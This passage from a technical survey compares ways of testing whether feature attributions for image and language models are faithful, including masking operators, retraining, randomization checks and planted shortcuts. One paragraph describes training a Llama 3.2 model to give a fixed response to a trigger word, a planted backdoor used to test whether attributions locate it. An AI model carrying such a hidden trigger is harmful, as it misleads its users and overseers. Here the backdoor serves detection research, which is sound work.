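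The output may fall because the masked input is unlike the training data, even if masking removed little that the network needed. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the masked ones. New networks trained on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on such images.

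The replacement can also add evidence. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Blacking out part of a black cat may leave the network as confident as before, or make it more confident.

Even the shape of the mask can reveal the correct label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so the test blacks it out. The black patch still shows which side the object was on, and a network retrained on the masked images can learn to classify them by the patch's position. Its accuracy then stays high, so the good attribution gets a poor score.

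Rong and colleagues separate this leak from the information in the remaining pixels. If C is the class, M the mask, x′ the masked image and I the mutual information, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third is the information the mask would add if the masked image were already known.

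If left and right are equally likely, the class contains one bit of information. Once the object is gone, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. A black patch reveals the mask, so the third term, which is subtracted, is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling hid the patch completely, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0, as it should be.

### Retraining after removal

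Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which deals with the off-distribution problem by training networks from scratch on masked images. To mask the images, they compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. The lower a retrained network's test accuracy, the better the attribution.

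Retraining networks on modified images takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on three photograph collections, and also ran a version that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. They created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every fraction of features removed. They also did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than random too, but two of its variants did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

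ROAR tests a different network from the one the attributions describe, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is removed. But they argue that a drop in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network.

An experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining shows why the difference matters. They generated data with 16 features that shared a source of noise, but only four carried any signal. They treated a ranking that put the other 12 first as the worst possible. Without retraining, removing those 12 features quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until features that carried signal were removed, which they count as the correct result. But the 12 features are suppressors, like the heartbeat sensor in the section on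 linear models. The original model could use them to cancel noise in the other four, so removing them lowered its accuracy for a real reason. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the four alone. ROAR is therefore better at showing which features hold information that is missing from the rest of the data than at showing what a particular network used.

### Negative scores that survive removal

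Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of the poor performance of attribution methods on ROAR to the sign of the scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image. Such pixels often belong to the object. For instance, a wing shape shared by two kinds of bird may get a negative score for one because it is stronger evidence for the other. After ROAR removes the better evidence, the wing is the best remaining clue, and a retrained network learns to use it.

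Removing pixels by the absolute size of their scores avoids this. In one comparison with 90% of pixels removed, this brought accuracy for Integrated Gradients to 6% below that for random removal. Similarly, squaring the scores moved Hooker and colleagues' three basic methods from worse than random to slightly better. But the gain was much smaller than for SmoothGrad-Squared, so the sign of the scores explains only part of the pattern.

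Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain only the network's final layer. They use a tenth of the training images and a tenth as many passes through them, which takes about a hundredth of the compute of full retraining. In their small-scale tests, Integrated Gradients ranked first, then SmoothGrad, then plain gradients. They take this ranking's match with theoretical expectations as support for their test, which is close to circular because the test is meant to check those expectations. They also replaced removed pixels with the reference value that Integrated Gradients used, which gives that method an advantage. Even so, Integrated Gradients did little better than random on one of two larger networks, a transformer.

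### Filling in from neighbouring pixels

RemOve And Debias (ROAD), which Rong and colleagues proposed, tries to hide the mask instead of retraining the network. It uses noisy linear imputation, which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, use a version that gives each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal neighbours a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.9 and the diagonal ones all 0.6, the removed pixel becomes

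4·(1/6)·0.9 + 4·(1/12)·0.6 = 0.8

before the noise. When some neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing pixels together as a system of linear equations.

Skipping the retraining saves up to 99% of the computation. Rong and colleagues also found that ROAD ranked Integrated Gradients and two of its variants consistently, whether they removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. With earlier tests, the ranking depended heavily on the order of removal.

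Interpolation can restore information that the test was supposed to remove. An isolated pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so its interpolated value may be almost identical to the original. A large solid region is much harder to rebuild from its edges. Two attributions can therefore mark equally important pixels but get different scores because one marks scattered pixels and the other marks clumps.

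### Why blurred heatmaps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that the shape of the removed area affects the ROAR result even when the attribution is unrelated to the network. They ran ROAR on bird photographs with two random controls, one that removed scattered pixels and one that removed a single rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, where lower counts as better.

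| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

An attribution could easily beat the first control and lose to the second. This may be one reason SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in ROAR, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

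Song and colleagues also blurred nine kinds of heatmap before running the test on three datasets at three removal fractions. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81, so hiding the mask did not remove the effect.

Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. Song and colleagues prove that a score can improve even when the processed heatmap has lost all information about the network. In their example, an input has two random features and the class equals the first. An attribution marks the first feature for one network and the second for another. After processing, it always marks the first. Removing that feature destroys all information about the class, so the average score improves, but the attribution no longer depends on the network.

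The blurring results are weaker evidence of bias than the random rectangles. Averaging neighbouring attribution scores can make a noisy ranking more accurate without adding information, just as averaging repeated measurements reduces error. A random rectangle contains no information about the network's decision, so its good evaluation results must come from its shape.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

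F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, is a compromise between retraining the network and leaving it unchanged. It fine-tunes the original network on randomly masked inputs and then runs the removal test on the fine-tuned version. Because the masks do not depend on any attribution, the network cannot learn to infer the class from the shape of an attribution's mask. Researchers can also use one fine-tuned network to compare many attribution methods, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each method and each fraction of features removed.

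Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, point out that F-Fidelity needs access to the model's weights and separate fine-tuning for each dataset. An outside auditor who can only query a model cannot use it. The fine-tuned network also differs slightly from the one being explained. Training with features missing at random encourages a network to use backup evidence, so it may depend less on any single feature than the original.

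### Reconstructing the image with a diffusion model

Zhu and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fill the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Their test, FUD, keeps the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and replaces the rest with random noise, which the diffusion model turns into plausible content. After every denoising step, FUD restores the kept pixels to their original values. The score is based on the network's confidence as FUD keeps fewer pixels, and a higher score is better.

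A generator could spoil the test by drawing a new dog where it had removed one. To prevent this, the last 5% of the steps change the image in the direction

∇log P(x) − ∇log P(y | x)

The first gradient makes the image more realistic. Subtracting the second, which comes from the network under test, makes the image less like the predicted class y. The second gradient would be unreliable on images that are still mostly noise, so the program does not use it earlier.

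With 100 steps, the test takes about 4 seconds per image for each attribution, so comparing 11 methods on 1,000 images takes about 12 hours per network. This is much faster than ROAR but much slower than painting pixels black.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a detector for off-distribution inputs could distinguish the filled images from real ones. In the table, 1 means it separated them perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

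| Masking | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images were the hardest to detect, though its lead over ROAD on ResNet-50 was small. The new filling also changed which methods looked faithful. ISA, a recent method that ranked first of 11 on insertion, fell to tenth, while Integrated Gradients rose from seventh to third.

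It is unclear whether the new order is more accurate. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that under FUD, confidence falls more smoothly and images are more similar to the originals. But a random ranking might also produce a smooth curve, and they did not test one. Similarity to the original may not be an advantage, because a filling that restored the removed evidence would also be similar. Subtracting the network's gradient creates the opposite risk. It moves the filled pixels away from the predicted class, so confidence may fall because of the filling even if the kept pixels are the right ones.

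### Testing the operator with a random ranking

Hsieh and colleagues propose an operator called Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), along with ways to check operators. AIM makes an adversarial copy of the input, which is a copy altered within a set limit to make the network fail. It alters the copy in 10 small steps, each of which increases the network's error. The limit is set so that the network's accuracy on the full copies falls to about chance. AIM then removes a feature by replacing its value with the value from the copy.

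One way to check a replacement method is to rank the features at random. Removing features from the top of the ranking should then lower accuracy as much as removing them from the bottom, so the area between the two accuracy curves should be zero. For photographs, the area was 0.000 for AIM, −0.001 for zeros and 0.022 for ROAD-style interpolation. For time windows in EEG recordings of brain activity, it was 0.003 for AIM, 0.126 for zeros and 0.006 for ROAD-style interpolation.

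A large area between the two curves suggests a problem with the operator, but a small area is only weak evidence that the operator is sound. Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so the curves should match on average even if the operator badly damages the input. This is why replacing features with zeros passes the check on photographs.

The random ranking's accuracy curve is more informative. On photographs, setting pixels to zero in random order caused 76% of the accuracy loss from masking everything, averaged over the steps. The best attribution method raised this only to 84%. With AIM, the figures were 53% for random order and 73% for the best method, which makes it much easier to tell a good ranking from a random one.

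A second check ranks the attribution methods twice, once removing the most relevant features first and once removing the least relevant first, and compares the two rankings. Hsieh and colleagues ran it on 48 combinations of dataset, network and feature type. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of them, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8.

| Data | Combinations | AIM most consistent | Interpolation | Zeros |
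|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Audio | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| EEG | 27 | 17 | 4 | 6 |

On ImageNet, interpolation was more consistent than AIM for all three networks. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistency does not show that an operator is unbiased, because interpolation can produce consistent rankings by leaving useful information in place. For the same reason, AIM's 30 wins do not show that AIM is unbiased.

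Their most important result is that changing the operator often changed which method ranked as most faithful. The next table shows the top-ranked method for each operator.

| Features | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pixels | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio waveform | Gradient, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute |
| Audio spectrogram | SmoothGrad, absolute | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
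| EEG channels | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG time windows | SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradient times input, absolute | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

AIM selects a different attribution method from the other two in every row. Some of these differences are trivial, such as on images, where the area between the curves under AIM was 0.538 for Smooth Grad-CAM++ and 0.533 for Grad-CAM, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. But the disagreement on spectrograms is real. The plain gradient scored 0.657 under interpolation but 0.003 under AIM, close to the 0.001 for a random ranking.

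A linear model suggests why. Setting feature i to zero lowers the output by w_i·x_i, its contribution. An adversarial copy instead moves each feature by some amount ε in whichever direction lowers the output, so feature i lowers it by ε·|w_i|. Zeros should therefore favour methods that return contributions, while AIM should favour methods that return the size of the coefficients. The table mostly fits this account. In the five audio and EEG rows, a version of Integrated Gradients scored best three times with zeros, and absolute or squared gradients scored best four times with AIM. Much of the disagreement over which method is most faithful may again come from the difference between coefficients and contributions.

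### Comparing an explanation with random sets of words

ICE, the test that Basu and Chakraborty developed for language models, builds the random control into the score. It keeps the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that an attribution ranks highest, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

where s is the model's score for its original answer. If the scores are 0.72 for the kept tokens, 0.50 for the empty text and 0.78 for the full text, retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. ICE then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution beats, so 50% is about what guessing would achieve.

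Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention weights and gradients as attributions. They either deleted the other 80% of the tokens or used retrieval infill, which replaces them with passages from other examples after filtering out words that would reveal a label.

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task from the previous section, the two operators led to opposite conclusions about attention. Under deletion, attention had a win rate of 86.4%, slightly better than the gradient's 83.7%. Under infill, attention's win rate was 42.6%, which is worse than guessing, while the gradient's barely changed, at 83.4%.

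Neither figure is clearly right. Deletion leaves a handful of disconnected words. Infill produces more natural text, but the inserted words may contain evidence of their own, and in a sentence pair they can change the correct answer.

This gap of 44 percentage points is an outlier. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points. For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the two win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but infill gave higher ones for most models on long film reviews, where Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill.

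Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English settings had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful" and warn that they mislead users. But most of the 18 win rates were close to chance, and only two were below 40%, the limit Basu and Chakraborty use elsewhere for the same label. GPT-2's attention on French reviews failed more clearly, with a win rate of 15.8% under deletion and 23.9% under infill. Sufficiency scores without a random control would not have revealed any of these cases.

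Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether win rates on e-SNLI correlated with how well the chosen tokens matched the words people had marked as reasons. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for the three models they checked. This supports the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, although an imprecise measure of faithfulness would also weaken the correlation.

### Whether any operator is neutral

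Each operator measures the effect of a different change, so none is neutral. Using a fixed colour shows the effect of changing a pixel to that colour. Interpolation shows what a pixel adds to its surroundings, and retraining shows what a new network cannot recover from the other pixels. AIM measures how sensitive the network is to adversarial changes.

More realistic fillings do not solve this problem. In the earlier version of the running example, the function ignores x4, which always equals x3. If x3 were removed, a perfectly realistic operator would infer its value from x4 and put it back. The output would not change, so x3 would seem irrelevant even though the function uses it. Setting x3 to 0 avoids this but brings back the impossible inputs described earlier.

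Reporting results under several operators at least shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of operator. If an attribution does well under operators with different weaknesses, as Qwen's did under deletion and infill, no single masking artefact is likely to explain the result. If results differ between operators, researchers have to state which change their claim about faithfulness refers to. The random control shows how much damage each operator does regardless of the ranking, which makes results easier to compare across operators.

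The control does not cancel all of an operator's effects. Llama 3.2's two win rates differed by 44 points even though both came from comparisons with random token sets. Several operators can also share a bias, as ROAR and ROAD do in favour of blurred heatmaps. For images, a better control would match the attribution's shape as well as the number of pixels removed. One simple way would be to rank an image's pixels by a different image's heatmap, which keeps the typical clumps but breaks the link to the decision being explained.

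## Tests where the right answer is known

Every removal test depends on a masking operator, and no operator is neutral. Other tests avoid ranking and removing features by using cases where researchers already know something about the right answer. They may know that two networks have learned different things, so the networks' heatmaps should differ, or they may have planted the evidence that a network relies on.

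### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an attribution should change if the network loses what it learned in training. In their first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should not resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels.

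Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which blocks negative signals in the backward pass, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector produces similar pictures without using a network.

Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass the weight randomization test depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird was still visible in their heatmaps after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or its difference from a reference, so the image can remain visible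 in the heatmap even when the gradient is noise.

### Why a faithful heatmap may barely change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures may be due to the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to the digit for lack of anything else, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the label. The two networks' heatmaps would then be similar even if both were faithful.

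Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks with more than one object. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object for each trained network, and their heatmaps for untrained networks looked different from those for trained ones. Yona and Greenfeld judged the heatmaps by eye, so the results show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but not how accurately it does so.

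*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) criticizes randomizing the upper layers first, because the lower layers are still trained and any feature they ignore remains irrelevant. The running example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, shows this at the input (1, 1, 1), where the hidden neuron max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) is off. If the output layer gives this neuron a random weight u and x3 a random weight v, the gradient changes from (0, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0, v), so x1 and x2 still score 0. Those zeros are correct for both networks, but the ranking by absolute score is unchanged for any non-zero v, which would count as a failure in the sanity check.

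Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues compare two equally large groups of neurons that feed into a neuron with random weights. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, their theorem implies that the weaker group rarely contributes more (at most about 3% of the time when the stronger group's contribution is positive). In residual networks, part of the signal bypasses the randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones. Because the output changed only partly, a heatmap that changed completely would misrepresent the network.

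### Why noise scores well

The measure of similarity causes another problem. Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures. For patches A and B, one of its factors is

(2·σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C2 is a small constant. If B is unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the factor. The test counts low similarity as good, so a method can do well merely by being noisy. Gradients of deep networks are noisy anyway, which may explain part of their success.

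Binder and colleagues found that the randomization test and a removal test gave very different rankings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when the highest-scoring patches were blurred, but worse on the randomization test. Several of the researchers helped develop LRP, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their arguments about noise and unchanged layers do not depend on LRP. They recommend using randomization only to check whether a heatmap responds to the weights, not to rank methods that pass.

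*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) cautions that the outcome of this check depends on how the random weights are drawn, although Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two different distributions.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it with the heatmap from the randomized network. This made gradient-based methods look worse, as expected if noise had been helping them. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explained only a small part of the differences.

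Efficient MPRT abandons similarity. It sorts the scores in a heatmap into bins and calculates their entropy, H = −Σ p_i·log(p_i), where p_i is the fraction of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy when all the weights become random:

(H after − H before) / H before

Under this entropy measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the original verdict. Every method's heatmaps changed to some extent, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test. But entropy depends only on how many pixels have each score, so shuffling a heatmap's pixels would not change its entropy. The revised tests usually scored higher than the original in a check of how reliably each test responded to small and large disturbances, but often by less than the margin of error. No version scored above 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

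### Changing the class

Testing class sensitivity doesn't require altering the network. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the heatmap for "dog" should differ from the one for "cat". LRP rules that propagate only positive relevance can fail this test, as Sixt and Landgraf found with their question-answering network.

The four-photograph grids that Danese and colleagues used to compare RISE and KernelSHAP also test class sensitivity, because each photograph shows a different class. A method that ignored the class would return the same heatmap for all four classes, so on average 25% of its positive attribution would fall on the correct photograph, however neatly it outlined the objects. RISE scored 28%, barely above that baseline, while KernelSHAP scored 85%, which shows that its attributions depend strongly on the class.

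The grid is unlike an ordinary photograph, and heatmaps for different classes need not always differ. For example, two dog breeds may share most of their evidence. In a network with two classes and a single output, the logit for one class is the negative of the logit for the other. The correct scores then differ only in sign, so heatmaps of absolute scores should be identical.

### Planting a shortcut

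A method can respond to both the weights and the class and still highlight the wrong features. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether attributions find the words that a network relies on. They worked with short film-review sentences (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. To each dataset they added copies of existing texts with special words inserted, and set the labels according to one of three rules:

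- **Single word:** one special word means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Word in context:** these words determine the label only if a third special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and their order determines the label.

For the rules that involve two words, they also inserted single special words into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so a network could not succeed by responding to one word alone.

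They then checked that the networks had learned the rules. On new texts where the special words determined the label, their accuracy was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for networks trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

The table shows how well each method found the planted words in SST2. A score of 1 means the planted words always ranked at the top. For a two-word rule, a score of 0.5 means the method found half of them. BERT is a transformer, while an LSTM is an older kind of network that processes words in sequence.

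| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

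The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on the two-word rules. A test with only single words would have missed this, because all four methods did well on the LSTM in that case.

Small implementation choices also had large effects. Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which must be reduced to one importance value. Bastings and colleagues got the good BERT results by using the list's Euclidean norm (its length as a vector). Using the average instead lowered the test score to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the datasets and rules. For Integrated Gradients on BERT with a single planted word, using zeros instead of BERT's mask token as the reference lowered the test score from 0.71 to 0.29. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large.

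### What the planted evidence leaves open

High accuracy on the planted texts shows that a network uses the rule, but not how it computes the answer. Suppose a planted watermark always appears twice, as x1 and x2. One network might output x1, another x2 and a third the larger of the two. All three would be perfectly accurate, but the correct scores would be (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. For the third, they would depend on how credit should be divided between the two copies. The two-word rules avoid this particular problem because neither word is enough by itself.

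Planted evidence may also be easier to find than natural evidence. Danese and colleagues trained small networks to detect a checkerboard among squares with other patterns. Their attribution method, WaFR, hides large regions first and subdivides those that affect the output most. They acknowledge that this search can miss redundant evidence, because hiding one copy has little effect if another remains. The experiment does not test this weakness because it uses a single checkerboard.

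### Networks built by hand

One way to know how a network computes its answer is to choose its weights. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each perform one known operation. In one network, a feature can cancel the effect of another. In a second, a feature switches the weight of another between two values. A third has features for which 0 is a meaningful value, as it is for heart rate. Another computes a logical OR.

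The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) between each method's scores and the expected scores, averaged over five trials with 1,000 inputs each.

| Method | Switching | Cancelling | Meaningful zero | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
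| LIME | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Gradient times input always gives a feature with value 0 a score of 0, which explains its large error on meaningful zeros. The causes of some other errors are less clear. Lee and colleagues derived the expected scores by setting features to a reference value, usually 0, which assumes one definition of contribution. In the switching network, Shapley values would give some credit to the feature that changes the weight, so their error may reflect a different way of dividing the credit.

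KernelSHAP's errors are more likely to come from sampling too few masks than from fitting a linear surrogate to a non-linear model, which is the explanation Lee and colleagues give. With enough masks, KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values for any model, and Shapley value sampling estimates the same values with much smaller errors on two of these networks.

The hand-built networks also exposed a problem with the implementation of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used attribution library. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they cannot affect the probabilities and should score 0. Captum's DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 because it applied a normalization step to the probabilities, while the original method applies it to the logits. Moving the step to the logits reduced the error to 0.

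Lee and colleagues warn that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones, and their own comparison supports this. When they used networks trained to do the same tasks, the error of Integrated Gradients on cancellation fell from 0.175 to 0.060, and the error of gradient times input on OR fell from 3.287 to 0.066. The trained networks had not learned every task exactly, so the expected scores may have been slightly wrong for them.

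Such errors are hard to interpret when the model has been trained, as the benchmark's images show. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and balanced the combinations so that the background gave no clue to the label. About 95% of the attribution fell on the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. The methods may have been less faithful for the transformer, or the transformer may have used the background. Its accuracy of 82% is consistent with either explanation.

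Their language-model test has the same ambiguity. They trained a version of Llama 3.2 to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Deleting words one at a time placed all the attribution on the trigger for a model trained to respond especially reliably, but only 8% for the ordinary version. Integrated Gradients placed 4% on the trigger for the reliable model and slightly below 0% for the ordinary one.

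### Birds with removable parts and photographs with missing patches

FunnyBirds, a 2023 benchmark, uses synthetic pictures of birds to test explanations part by part. Removing a whole wing or beak is easier to interpret than blacking out an arbitrary group of pixels. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth credit FunnyBirds with keeping the altered pictures similar to the training data and preventing the deletions from revealing the class. Its main limitation is that the pictures are not natural photographs.

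They designed the in-domain single deletion score (IDSDS) to bring these advantages to real photographs. They train a network on images with one patch missing, so that such images are within its training distribution. They then delete each patch in turn and compute the rank correlation between the drops in output and the patches' attribution scores. Unlike in ROAR, the position of the missing patch cannot reveal the class, because the choice of patch does not depend on the image's content. In their illustration, Grad-CAM scores 0.24 and Integrated Gradients 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

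Hesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's averaging made every method worse, whereas Yeh and colleagues reported that it improved infidelity scores for gradients on handwritten digits. Taking absolute values also lowered the scores. Deeper and wider networks had lower attribution quality, and networks designed to be explainable did best. Attribution quality also traded off against accuracy.

The known answer in IDSDS is the effect of removing one patch, which is also what occlusion measures. IDSDS therefore misses joint effects, as occlusion does, and would give the attribution (0, 0, 0.5) a perfect score in the running example.

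### Heatmaps for detecting AI-generated photographs

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested attributions on fake photographs in marketplace reviews. Their training data contained an accidental shortcut, because the genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. A detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on new images, but only 0.7254 after the researchers converted the generated images to WebP.

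The first fix converted only the generated images before training, but the new detector learned to rely on other traces of compression. It gave unconverted generated files a median 0.0004 probability of being fake. Giving real and generated images the same final encoding largely solved the problem.

One test of a detector's heatmaps used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited a known region and 60 images that were entirely generated. Regions were blurred in the order of their heatmap scores, and the average drop in the detector's logit was compared with the drop for a random map. Two other control maps, a blob in the centre and a map of the image's edges, also did not use the detector.

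On the first repaired detector, no heatmap beat the random map. But this detector had called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, so the heatmaps had little to explain. On the final detector, 12 of 17 heatmaps beat the random map on edited photographs, and 8 did on generated ones. The table shows some of these results, and its last column measures overlap with the edited region, where 1 is perfect.

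| Map | Advantage over random, edited | Advantage over random, generated | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 0.170 |
| Centre | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edges | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 | 0.360 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.180 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 | +0.059 | 0.466 |
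| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 |

The centre and edge controls did not reliably beat random on either set, and neither did any version of Grad-CAM. Yet the centre map matched the edited regions almost exactly as well as the researchers' own region ensemble did, and much better than occlusion did. The location of an edit therefore does not show which pixels the detector used. Even that location is uncertain, because the editing tools also changed pixels outside the requested region. For one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside that region.

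The positive results also have limits. The final detector recognized only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake, and the test altered regions only by blurring them, as the occlusion method does to compute its scores. On the first repaired detector, replacing regions with an average colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of the advantage for the researchers' region-based methods. Kuturin and colleagues therefore offer their region ensemble as a way to locate edits, not to explain the detector's decision.

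## Clarity and its relation to faithfulness

An attribution can do well on every test described so far and still be hard to read, for instance because it gives small scores to thousands of pixels. Researchers therefore often report a measure of clarity alongside one of faithfulness, as Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez do in *NObSP* (2026). *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) gives the usual reason, that sparser attributions take less mental effort to understand, but clarity measures assume this without testing it.

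### Three measures of clarity

Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity with entropy. They first convert each score into its share of the total, ignoring signs:

p_i = |a_i| / (|a_1| + … + |a_d|)

complexity = −Σ p_i·ln(p_i)

Complexity is 0 if one feature has the whole score and ln d if all d features have equal scores.

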